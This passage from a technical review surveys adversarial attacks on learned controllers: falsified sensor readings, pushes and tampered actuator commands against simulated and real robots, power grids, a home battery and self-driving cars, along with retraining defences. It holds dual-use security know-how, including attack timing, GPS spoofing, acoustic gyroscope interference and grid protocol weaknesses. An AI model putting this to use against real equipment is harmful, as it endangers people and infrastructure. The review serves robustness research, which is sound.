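The return was a poor warning sign in MetaDrive, where it fell only from 257 without an attack to between 247 and 256 under attack. The total safety cost can also be misleading. In the drone's Circle task, budgets above 0.05 caused more violations per step but ended most episodes early, so the total fell.

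Fan and colleagues checked whether the danger score contributes anything by retraining it with the safe and practice labels shuffled. The test used the real controller's gradients and a budget of 0.10. The genuine score led to more violations than the shuffled version in all four car and drone tasks, for example 267 against 84 for the drone in the Run task.

Across 11 pairs of controllers trained independently for the same task, recordings from the other controller were typically as useful to the attacker as the target's own, with a median cost ratio of 1.03. In the car's Run task, another controller's recordings sometimes produced a working attack when the target's own did not. But the attack was less reliable on these controllers than in the main test, beating random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions with the target's own recordings and in 25 with the other controller's.

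Deliberately degrading the recordings before release gave inconsistent protection. It usually weakened the attack on the drone in the Circle task but often strengthened it in the Run task.

They also ran the attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. An image encoder compresses each camera picture into 128 numbers, and the policy receives these along with the robot's speed and turning rate. The attacker could change any of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of the 300 steps. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random noise and all 20 runs without an attack.

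Two action-difference attacks using the same substitute made the robot leave the track in 10 of 25 runs. Because these attacks had the same access as the new attack, comparing it with them gives stronger evidence for the danger score than comparing it with random noise. When the attacker could use the real policy's gradients, the robot left the track in all 5 runs.

In the robot experiment, Fan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the software between the camera and the policy. They did not try to fool the camera itself, and a change to the encoded numbers may not correspond to any scene a camera could record. They also did only a few runs, all with one robot on one track.

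### Steering a controller toward a chosen behavior

An attacker may want a particular behavior rather than a low return or a safety violation. For instance, someone might want a self-driving car to detour past a certain shop. The car could still earn a high reward on that route, so an attack that minimizes its reward would not produce the detour.

*RAT* (2024) pursues such goals with simulated robot arms. In one set of tests, the attacker tries to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The attacker describes the desired behavior with 1,000 to 7,000 labels per task. In another set of tests, the attacker uses 9,000 labels and can shift the observed positions by up to 5 centimeters.

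*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) describes an attack that uses demonstrations instead. The attacker records the desired behavior, then trains the perturbations by imitation learning until the controller reproduces it. This attack needs only limited access to the policy, whereas earlier attacks of this type could require its parameters.

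According to Fan and colleagues, the attack by Yamabe and colleagues requires the controller to take part in training the perturbations, while their own does not. Yamabe and colleagues' attack also needs recordings of the behavior the attacker wants. Fan and colleagues' attack needs only recordings of the task done safely, which an operator might publish to help others build safe controllers.

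## What happens when the attacker moves the actual state?

An attacker who moves the plant itself adds a disturbance to its dynamics. For the reactor this gives

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t+w_t$$

where $x$ is the temperature deviation, $u$ the controller's adjustment and $w$ a push, such as a burst of extra heat. The thermometer stays accurate, so the optimal policy still applies $-0.794x$ to the true deviation. A constant push of size $w$ shifts the temperature to

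$$x=\frac{w}{1-0.406}\approx 1.68\,w$$

A false reading harms the reactor through the policy's response to it. If the reading is one degree too low, the policy cools by 0.794 degrees too little, and the reactor responds exactly as it would to a push of 0.794 degrees. A policy that ignored the thermometer would be unaffected by false readings, but the smallest push would start a runaway. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that a policy chooses its action before the push arrives, so a smooth response to readings does not guarantee robustness to changes in the plant.

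Part of the damage comes from the push itself and part from how the policy responds. The optimal policy has a gain of 0.794. A gain of 1.2 would cancel each deviation in one step, so the temperature would never be off by more than the latest push, $w$. No policy can do better against an attacker who chooses the direction of each push. With the equipment again limited to half a degree per step, the optimal policy loses control of the reactor under a constant push of more than about 0.37 degrees per step, while a gain of 1.2 keeps control up to about 0.42. Above that, the equipment is too weak for any policy to keep control.

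Learned policies can respond much worse than this if a push carries the plant into rarely visited states, where the network may have large errors.

The policy also sees only the result of the push, not the push. It could work out the push by comparing each temperature with the one it expected, and then cancel a constant push completely. But if the attacker then reversed the push, the temperature would be off by $2w$ for a step, because the outdated correction would add to the new push. *ADAPT* (2026) gives a humanoid robot's policy an explicit estimate of the external force. With forces applied to its torso, the robot walked better than one without the estimate, even when the forces were larger than in training. However, these forces were preset and not chosen to mislead the estimate.

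### Robust MDPs

In Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, one pair of equations covers the possible points of attack:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t;\mu)+\nu_t,\qquad o_t=g(s_t)+\omega_t$$

Here $\mu$ stands for physical parameters such as friction and mass, which an added load would change, $\nu$ for a direct change to the state, such as a shove, and $\omega$ for an error in the observation.

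The standard model for changes to $\mu$ and $\nu$ is the robust MDP. It replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a collection $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, and a policy's value is its return under the worst of them. In the reactor, pushes of up to $w$ can put the next temperature deviation anywhere within $w$ of $1.2x+u$.

An SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every starting state. Robust MDPs are better behaved if the adversary can choose the worst transition separately for each state and action, a condition called (s,a)-rectangularity. The best achievable value then satisfies

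$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

As *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) recounts, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in 2005 that some deterministic policy is always optimal in this case. The policy knows the true state, so it can pick the best action for each state independently. In an SA-MDP, the attacker can make two states look alike, which forces the policy to treat them the same.

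Randomness can help again if the adversary must fix the transitions for all actions in a state at once. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that deterministic policies are not always sufficient under this weaker condition. As with the coin flip in the three-state example, randomness can help because the adversary commits before the policy draws its action.

Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic. A load strapped to a robot has a constant weight, but a rectangular model lets it be heavy in one posture and light in the next, whichever is worse. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, also covers non-rectangular sets. One such set, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often the dynamics may depart from normal.

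Control engineers have an older measure, the $H_\infty$ norm, that needs no fixed budget. Its square is the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, where energy means the sum of squares over time. For the reactor's temperature the norm is again 1.68, because a constant push is the most effective kind. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses a similar ratio in training, because an adversary rewarded only for damage can always do more by pushing harder. However, a ratio can hide thresholds, such as the 0.37-degree push at which the reactor's equipment fails.

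### Altered actuator commands

Lee and Lee list wind, contact forces, shifting payloads and actuator bias as typical disturbances. Applying forces or loads usually requires someone near the machine, but an attacker who has broken into the control software can change the commands before they reach the motors.

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) studied this attack on two simulated robots, a simple point robot and a two-wheeled car. Each robot had a policy for driving to a goal. To steer the robot to a different target, the attacker trained a second policy that perturbed every command. This second policy received a reward for bringing the robot closer to the attacker's target and a penalty if the robot reached its own goal. The attacker needed a working copy of the robot's policy to train against,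 but not its parameters.

The table shows how often the robots reached each goal in an episode of 1,000 steps, when the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart.

| | Attacker sees states and commands | Attacker sees commands only |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot: attacker's goal | 6.2 | 11.1 |
| Point robot: own goal | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Car: attacker's goal | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Car: own goal | 3.6 | 4.7 |

The attacker did better when it saw only the commands than when it also saw the states. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues suggest that the commands already contain what the attacker needs and that the states act as noise during learning. An attacker that used the extra information optimally could not do worse with it, so the difference reflects how hard the attack was to learn. For the point robot, four of five training runs succeeded with the commands alone, compared with two of five when the states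 were added. With so few runs, the averages are very uncertain.

The researchers expected moving the actual state to be harder than falsifying observations, because a policy that receives the true state corrects its course at the next step, which may cancel the perturbation. False readings deprive the policy of the information it needs to make that correction.

Some policies resisted the attack much better than others. Among 20 car policies that differed only in their random seed, those that most often used the maximum or minimum command gave the attacker the lowest rewards. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the reactor, where a stronger correction reduces the effect of a push. It conflicts with the advice for false readings, where Russo and Proutiere found smooth policies more robust. Constant full-strength commands also wear out machinery.

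Further training against the attacker reduced visits to the attacker's goal from 10.8 to 6.0 per episode. Without an attack, the retrained policies reached their own goal 9.4 times per episode, down from 11.5 before the further training.

### Pushing a four-legged robot

The most thorough study of a real robot is by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs roughly 50 kg.

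The first was a simple policy without cameras or other terrain sensors, walking across flat ground in simulation at 0.4 meters per second. Shi and colleagues tried four of the standard pushes engineers usually use to test such controllers: a constant force in a random direction, a random force that changed every two seconds, a full-strength force in a new direction every two seconds, and a single impact of 0.2 seconds. None made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limit, 100 newtons along each axis (about a fifth of the robot's weight), made it fall every time. Part of the adversary's advantage was that it could change the force at every control step, which the standard tests could not.

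One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also tried to bring the robot down. Each had five minutes with a joystick that could push the robot and override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, with average attack times of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to what a person could see on the screen and to five changes per second took 1.4 seconds. It had trained at length in simulation, though, so the contest mainly shows that a short manual test will probably miss the weakness.

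The second controller is far more robust. It rarely fails in the field, and the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, ran it on ANYmal. The adversary could use three channels and could change each value by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step.

| Channel | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the robot | 0.5 m/s forward or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning |
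| Orientation reading | 3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons |

No single channel was enough to make the robot fall, but any two were. This result depends on the ranges, since a large enough force alone would topple any robot. Still, this controller would have passed a test of one channel at a time.

Shi and colleagues tested the real robot only with false orientation readings and hostile commands, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. The evidence for physical pushes therefore comes from simulation. As the simulation had predicted, the real robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees. The 2-degree attack was a scaled-down copy of the 3-degree one, so an adversary trained specifically for 2 degrees might still have succeeded.

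An error of three degrees is realistic, since the robot's own orientation estimate was at times off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal operation is "non-negligible". But the errors would also have to follow a damaging sequence and coincide with unfortunate commands, which is much less likely to happen by chance than an error of that size.

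Timing probably matters because a walking robot is less stable in some parts of its stride. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, suggests that an attacker could read the stride from a video feed and strike at those moments. In simulation, the adversary of Shi and colleagues also used the terrain, turning the robot toward the edge of a staircase before making it fall.

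### Why the negated reward failed

Many attacks train the adversary on the negative of the robot's own reward. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the robot walked badly but did not fall. Its reward consisted mostly of terms for following the commanded speed and avoiding high motor torques. A fall ended the episode with a reward of 0, whereas a robot that kept stumbling collected penalties. If the penalty is 0.1 per step, for example, 1,000 steps of stumbling give a total of −100. An adversary that minimizes the reward will therefore keep the robot upright.

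Their adversary instead lost a point for every step on which the robot had not failed. It earned smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and driving the motors beyond their torque limits. The attack did not work without the per-step penalty. It still worked without the tilting and shaking terms, or without the torque term, but took almost three times as long to train.

The negated reward can still work for an attacker who only wants poor performance. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses it against a simulated ANYmal to avoid designing a separate objective by hand.

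The adversary also tended to jump between the largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors do not do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalized large weights in the adversary's network, which made the attacks smoother.

### What retraining achieved

Shi and colleagues then continued training the competition controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. A new adversary could not make the retrained robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator pushed it. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard where the original controller had quickly lost it. The average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 meters per second.

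A policy can still have weaknesses after a search fails to find any, and Shi and colleagues do not guarantee otherwise. In another of their experiments, a weakness survived retraining. They trained the simple policy with pushes from the front and back only, so sideways pushes led to states it had hardly seen. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the policy resisted those pushes, but a second adversary succeeded by pushing the robot to the right. A second round of retraining improved the policy's resistance to pushes in both directions.

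Training with random pushes helped less. A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned adversary limited to the same force still made it fall.

Controllers without neural networks can have this weakness too. Shi and colleagues also used false orientation readings and adversarial commands to make a simulated robot fall under model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the robot.

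### Humanoid robots since 2025

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar attack to the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The adversary can alter observations, actions and motor torques, and it receives a penalty for each step on which it does so. The table shows how often the robot completed its task in simulation.

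| Training | Under random perturbations | Under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random perturbations | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned attack | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The random and adversarial perturbations had the same limits, so the 94% success rate under random disturbances did not measure worst-case performance. The adversary did not perturb the robot on flat ground, but perturbed it a few times as it was about to climb stairs.

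The policy trained against the attack also did better on real terrain without an attacker. Over 20 attempts each, it climbed stairs 85% of the time, compared with 45% for the policy trained on random perturbations, and managed slopes 90% of the time, compared with 55%.

Hostile or faulty commands alone can make a control policy fail if they vary enough. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), random noise in the speed commands reduced a two-legged robot's success rate to 12% at the highest level tested. The success rate with adversarial training was 73%.

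*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) pits attack programs against defense programs on a humanoid, and each side revises its code in response to the other. Without a defense, 30 of 40 attacks disrupted the robot's mission. Conflicting motor commands and false motion-sensor readings made the robot fall, and a slow drift in its measured position led it off its route.

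Fixed push tests remain in use. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) compares controllers on a grid of 60 disturbances, where a learned controller survived 77% of the time and a model-based one 50%. Such a grid is good for measuring how strong a push a robot can take, but the results of Shi and colleagues suggest that it will not find a sequence of weak pushes that does the same damage.

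### Why small deviations can grow

A weak push matters most if its effect grows after the push has ended. The Lyapunov exponent measures this growth. Start the same system twice, a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, and let $d_t$ be the distance after $t$ steps. The largest exponent is

$$\lambda_1=\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{d_0\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

so a small deviation changes by a factor of about $e^{\lambda_1}$ per step. Without control, the reactor has an exponent of $\ln 1.2\approx0.18$, and deviations grow. With the optimal policy, it is $\ln 0.406\approx-0.90$, and they die out.

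A system with several state variables has one exponent for each independent direction. If the largest is positive but their sum is negative, nearby trajectories separate exponentially yet remain within a limited region. Such a system is chaotic, so nobody can predict its long-term behavior from an approximate measurement.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for trained policies on seven simulated tasks, using three learning algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) with three training runs each. On the simple tasks, moving a point or balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 produced stable systems, while Dreamer V3 produced slightly chaotic ones. On the tasks with a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah", all three algorithms produced chaotic systems.

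In one test, Young and Pugeault changed the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees. The SAC policy received accurate readings throughout, but the walker's movements were clearly different after about 50 steps, and its total reward also changed. The table gives the exponents for Dreamer V3 before and after Young and Pugeault added a training penalty for predicted trajectories that spread apart, along with the number of steps a small deviation takes to grow tenfold at each rate.

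| Task | Exponent | Steps to tenfold | Exponent with penalty | Steps to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | 71 | −0.028 | Shrinks |
| Cart and pole, balance | 0.025 | 92 | 0.023 | 100 |
| Cart and pole, swing up | 0.015 | 155 | 0.024 | 98 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 14 | 0.065 | 35 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 14 | 0.141 | 16 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 17 | 0.111 | 21 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 68 | 0.028 | 81 |

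At the rate for walking, a deviation grows about 3,200-fold in 50 steps, so 0.0005 degrees would become 1.6 degrees. The penalty reduced the exponent in six of the seven tasks, but only the point mass became stable. Average rewards stayed similar in most tasks.

Young and Pugeault also found an exponent of zero when the controller did nothing, and inferred that the policies themselves influence stability. This is weak evidence for the walker, because without control it collapses and lies still. The comparison therefore cannot separate the policy's effect on stability from the difficulty of walking.

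A robot can still walk well when the exponent is positive, because two walkers can be in very different positions while both walk well. The Dreamer V3 policy still averaged 949 out of 1,000 on the walking task. Chaos matters for safety if some of the diverging trajectories are bad, as happened with the SAC walker, where changing only the size of a single initial perturbation led to large differences in total reward.

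A negative exponent does not protect against a large push, because it describes only tiny deviations. The reactor with limited cooling has an exponent of −0.90 near its target, but a deviation of 2.5 degrees still makes it run away.

Young and Pugeault argue that an attacker could exploit chaos by injecting perturbations repeatedly to keep the system on its worst trajectories, but they did not test this. Chaos would also make it harder for the attacker to plan, since a small error in the attacker's model of the plant would grow as fast as the effect of a perturbation. A long sequence of pushes fixed in advance would soon be mistimed. The learned adversaries of Shi and colleagues avoid this problem because they observe the robot and choose again at every step.

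## What has been shown on power grids, buildings, vehicles and robots?

False readings have defeated learned controllers for power grids, buildings and cars only in simulators. The only physical demonstrations are on two robots. False orientation readings and hostile commands toppled one with four legs, and altered camera data sent a small wheeled one off its indoor track.

### Voltage control in distribution grids

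A distribution grid carries electricity from substations to customers, and its voltage usually has to stay within 5% of the nominal value. Solar panels make this harder because their output changes with the weather. To correct the voltage, a controller can adjust solar inverters, batteries, capacitor banks and the tap changers that alter a transformer's output voltage in small steps.

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a DQN-type controller for a simulated test grid with 123 buses (connection points) and 20 solar installations. The controller acts once an hour. Its reward penalizes voltage deviations, power losses and frequent switching of equipment.

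The attacker could change only the voltage readings, each by up to 0.1. This limit appears to be a fraction of the nominal voltage, so it would be 12 volts on a 120-volt supply. It is twice the deviation allowed in the actual voltage, so when a bus is at exactly the right voltage, its reading can be far too high or far too low.

The attacks used the controller's own Q-values to steer it toward the action with the lowest value. The table shows the results over 50 simulated days.

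| Attack | Average return per day | Voltage violations per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.1 | 0.5 |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | −23.3 | 2.5 |
| PGD (20 gradient steps) | −20.0 | 4.5 |

FGSM reduced the return more, but PGD caused almost twice as many violations, so comparing them by return alone would make the less dangerous attack look like the worst case.

The ordinary controller was not very good even without an attack, allowing 650 violations in 1,200 hours. Without an attacker, the controllers that Chung and Zhang trained with attacks also did slightly better than the ordinary one, with returns of −6.9 and −6.7. Some of the ordinary controller's vulnerability may therefore come from poor training. The controller trained against PGD had no violations under either attack, but neither attack optimizes over future steps, so this is not a worst-case result.

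### Switching power lines

Grid operators can also relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect at substations. *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions that began in 2019, made this a standard test for reinforcement learning. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), agents trained for this task coped fairly well with random changes to their readings. When an attacker instead chose changes of only 5% in overall size to distort the agents' actions, average reward fell by more than 75% and the simulated grid failed much sooner.

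Power-grid research often uses "adversary" to mean something other than an attacker who falsifies the controller's readings. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes a competition in which the adversary disconnects power lines more or less at random, which changes the grid itself but leaves the agent's readings accurate. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024), the adversary represents ordinary uncertainty about how much power enters the grid. A controller that passes either test could still be easy to deceive with readings chosen by an attacker.

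The test grids are also small and simplified. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a 14-bus grid, calls the gap between these simulations and real grids a significant challenge. Its agents struggled even against the competition's adversary, which disconnects power lines.

False data can also mislead conventional grid controllers. According to *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020), it can make voltage control send wrong commands to tap changers and capacitor banks, raising the voltage that the control is supposed to hold steady. *False Data Injection Threats in Active Distribution Systems* (2021) cites experiments on a distribution system in China in which reactive power and voltage profiles fluctuated by up to 83%.

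An attacker can also exploit conventional controllers without falsifying anything. In the simulations of *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022), a malicious energy resource (such as a solar inverter) repeatedly raised and lowered its output. Voltage controllers elsewhere in the grid oscillated in response and amplified the disturbance. A reinforcement-learning attacker did more damage by discovering how large a step the controllers take when they correct the voltage. The paper suggests that an adaptive controller, possibly a learned one, could reduce the effect.

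It is therefore unclear whether replacing a conventional grid controller with a learned one makes the grid easier to attack. Answering that would require testing both controllers on the same grid against an attacker with the same access and budget.

### A home battery

The most detailed building study, Broda-Milian's master's thesis *The ART of CityLearn* (2024), looks at controllers for a battery in a house with solar panels. It uses a simulator that replays recorded weather and electricity data from California. Every hour, the controller reads 31 values and chooses how much to charge or discharge the battery to reduce electricity use. One version, trained with PPO, chooses among 20 fixed levels, while another, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), can choose any level.

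The thesis converts its perturbation budget into physical units, which few studies do. The table shows how much the attacker can change some of the readings with a budget of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Reading | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 1.3 °C |
| Relative humidity | 4.5 percentage points |
| Direct sunlight | 48 watts per square meter |
| Battery charge | 5 percentage points |
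| Household load | 0.34 kWh |
| Electricity price | 1.6 cents per kWh |
| Solar generation | 44 kWh |

Most of these changes are modest, but the last one is unrealistically large because the simulator scales solar generation incorrectly. The highest real reading comes out as 0.004 instead of 1, so a change of 0.05 is more than 12 times that reading. Reporting the budget as a single number can hide such mistakes.

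*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tests attacks on a learned controller with 20 charging levels. Without an attack, the controller reduced a house's electricity use to 88% of what the same house used without a learned controller. Standard gradient attacks changed about 99% of the controller's actions, but mostly to slightly different charging levels, and electricity use rose only to between 91% and 93% of that baseline.

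Steering the controller toward the worst possible action raised electricity use to 3.27 and made the battery swing between full charging and full discharging. But this attack needed changes about ten times as large, including temperature errors of several degrees at every reading.

Broda-Milian and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, a "bifurcation" attack meant only to reverse the decision, so that the battery charges when it should discharge or vice versa. The table compares it with an ordinary attack meant to cause any change in the action. Both used PGD with a budget of 0.05.

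| Controller | Attacker's aim | Electricity use | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 levels | Any change | 0.89 | 4% |
| 20 levels | Reversal | 0.96 | 26% |
| Any level | Any change | 1.02 | 27% |
| Any level | Reversal | 1.24 | 96% |

Under the strongest of these attacks, the house used 24% more electricity than it would have without the controller, while the 20-level controller still saved a little. The difference seems to come more from which actions were available to the controller than from the learning algorithm, because a PPO controller that could choose any level was also much easier to attack than the 20-level one.

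Realistic restrictions made the attack much weaker. Broda-Milian and colleagues reduced the budget to 0.03, left the clock and solar readings unchanged, and kept every other reading within its valid range. The last restriction alone removed more than a third of the damage, because the attacker could no longer use impossible values such as negative sunlight. With all the restrictions, the attack had a negligible effect on the 20-level controller but still harmed the other controller.

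To threaten the grid, an attacker would need to affect many homes at once, or a very large consumer such as an industrial park. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite simulations of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of the total load caused cascading failures with good timing. That attacker switched hacked household devices directly, so the simulations show what a coordinated change in demand could do, but not whether false readings could cause one.

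### Driving through an intersection

Two related studies attack a policy that drives a simulated car turning left across traffic at an intersection without signals. The policy reads the car's speed and heading, plus the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles within 200 meters. It controls only the car's acceleration. A run lasts at most 30 steps.

*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) trained an adversary to decide when to falsify the readings and which acceleration to provoke, and used a gradient method to compute the false readings. The table shows how often the car crashed in 100 runs for policies trained with four methods. FNI-RL is designed specifically for safe driving.

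| Attack | Steps attacked per run | PPO | SAC | TD3 | FNI-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Provoke random accelerations | 22–26 | 46% | 47% | 76% | 49% |
| Learned, at every step | 17–20 | 98% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned, at chosen moments | 2–3 | 96% | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| Replace the acceleration command | 2–4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Two or three well-timed false readings did almost as much damage as false readings throughout the run. They also worked nearly as well as taking over the accelerator and brakes directly.

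Fan and colleagues gave the adversary a point for each crash. They didn't use the negative of the car's own reward because that reward also depends on speed, so the adversary might have learned only to slow the car down. Negating the reward had failed for a similar reason in the attacks on the four-legged robot. The timed attacks barely changed the car's average speed for most policies, so monitoring speed would have given little warning.

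Fan and colleagues call their attack black-box because the adversary does not know the policy's parameters, but the two methods they use to compute the false readings, FGSM and PGD, normally need the policy's gradients. An attacker without those gradients would have to use a substitute policy.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, used the same task and attacked at most five steps per run. With a budget of 0.03, the success rate fell from 100% to 18% for the PPO policy and from 96% to 68% for a policy trained with an explicit limit on collisions. With a budget of 0.07, the rates fell to 10% and 39%.

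How small these changes are depends on how the inputs are scaled. If distances are divided by the 200-meter sensing range, a budget of 0.03 allows an error of 6 meters, more than the length of a typical car. If speeds are divided by the 15-meter-per-second maximum, the same budget allows an error of about half a meter per second. A 6-meter error in the position of an oncoming car is a serious sensor failure that could also cause a careful human driver to crash.

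Only the policy controls the car's acceleration in these simulations. A real car would probably also have an emergency braking system, which could prevent some of the crashes if it did not rely on the same falsified data.

### Chemical plants and drones

Process-control research often uses the Tennessee Eastman plant, a simulated chemical plant published in 1993 as a test problem. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), false sensor data raised the pressure in the plant's reactor above the safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals within about two hours, enough to risk an explosion. That study used machine learning to detect attacks, not to run the plant. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) tests sensor attacks on two published control strategies for the same plant. Neither study tests attacks on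 a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

These results show that a chemical plant can become dangerous quickly when its controller acts on false data. They don't show whether a learned controller would do better or worse. The outcome would also depend heavily on the plant's independent safety systems, which help against false readings only if they have their own trustworthy sensors.

For drones, the results on learned policies come from the simulated Run and Circle tasks, which are very different from guiding a drone outdoors.

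### How false readings could arise physically

In a simulation, the attacker adds a number to a reading. On real equipment, the easiest equivalent is to alter measurements as they travel over a network. Broda-Milian and colleagues point out that two communication protocols common in energy equipment let an intruder on the local network change data in transit. An attacker could also tamper with a sensor's software or reach a sensor in an unguarded location. Broda-Milian cites a 2021 count by Canada's cybersecurity agency of 128,000 internet-facing ports associated with industrial control equipment, 13% of them unpatched.

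Most civilian satellite navigation signals carry no proof of where they come from, so an attacker can make a receiver lock on to a stronger counterfeit signal and report a false position. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this on a yacht, with the owner's consent. They shifted its reported position slightly, and the corrections that followed took it off its intended course. The reactor responds in the same way to a biased thermometer. The yacht had a conventional navigation system, but a learned policy that steers by satellite position would receive the same false input.

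Interference with inertial sensors is harder to control. The tiny gyroscopes in drones measure rotation with a vibrating part, and sound at the right frequency can disturb it. In 2015, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, used sound to crash a drone with conventional flight control. The false signal depends on the sensor's mechanics, so an attacker would struggle to produce the exact sequence of errors that a learned adversary computes.

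Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. An attacker can send pulses that look like echoes from an object that isn't there. These false echoes tend to produce a large error in one part of the scene, whereas benchmark attacks usually make small changes to many inputs. The driving attacks also adjust the distance, direction and speed of six vehicles independently, which false echoes cannot do.

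An attacker can also put something misleading in the scene itself. According to Wei and colleagues, Buddareddygari and colleagues designed a fixed visual pattern that steers a simulated car toward a chosen state. An attacker needs no access to the car's software to use such a pattern, but cannot adapt it once the car is moving.

### Could an attacker reach every sensor at every step?

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the usual threat model assumes that the attacker can access the agent's observation channels or infer their contents. Most benchmarks go further and let the attacker rewrite every channel before every action. How realistic this is depends mainly on where the attacker gains access to the system.

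If all measurements pass through one gateway or server on their way to the controller, an intruder there could change all of them. In the voltage-control and home-battery studies, the controller acts once an hour, so the attacker would have enough time. A walking robot that acts 50 times per second leaves the attacker only 20 milliseconds to read the observation, compute a false one and deliver it.

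An attacker who gets in anywhere else will usually reach only some of the inputs. The home battery controller's 31 inputs include the time, weather forecasts, prices, the household load and the battery's charge. In a real house, these would probably come from several sources. Broda-Milian and colleagues mention that an attacker may be able to change sensor readings but not the controller's internal time. On a distribution grid, an attacker would have to compromise either the control center's incoming data or many separate devices to rewrite the voltage at every bus.

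Real readings are also linked by physics. The voltages in a grid have to satisfy the power-flow equations, and a car's reported speed has to match the change in its position. The attacks on voltage control and driving change each input separately within its limit, so they can create combinations that no real system would produce. An attacker who also had to keep the readings consistent would have fewer false readings to choose from, so the attack could do less damage but not more.

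Another common objection is that an attacker is unlikely to know the policy's parameters. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, leave white-box attacks, which require this knowledge, out of their survey because they consider them less feasible on real systems. Broda-Milian and colleagues reply that someone who cannot control the system could still copy the parameters from a backup server or get them through an employee. They also trained a substitute policy using only the controller's past readings and actions, which an attacker who can alter the readings can probably record. Attacks built with this substitute also increased electricity use, but needed larger changes to the readings.

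Some attacks need less access than the benchmarks allow. The timed driving attacks falsify only about a tenth of the readings, although the attacker still has to watch the whole run to choose when to attack. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also cites a comparison in which a constant perturbation did more damage than perturbations computed frame by frame. A constant perturbation can be prepared in advance and is easier to produce physically.

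An attacker who can falsify every reading might also be able to send commands straight to the equipment, and would then have no need to deceive the policy. Broda-Milian and colleagues argue that altering measurements requires less access than taking over the controller and can hide the cause of the damage. Their argument is plausible where sensors are scattered and the controller is well protected, but less convincing where commands and measurements travel over the same unprotected network.

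### The record of real incidents

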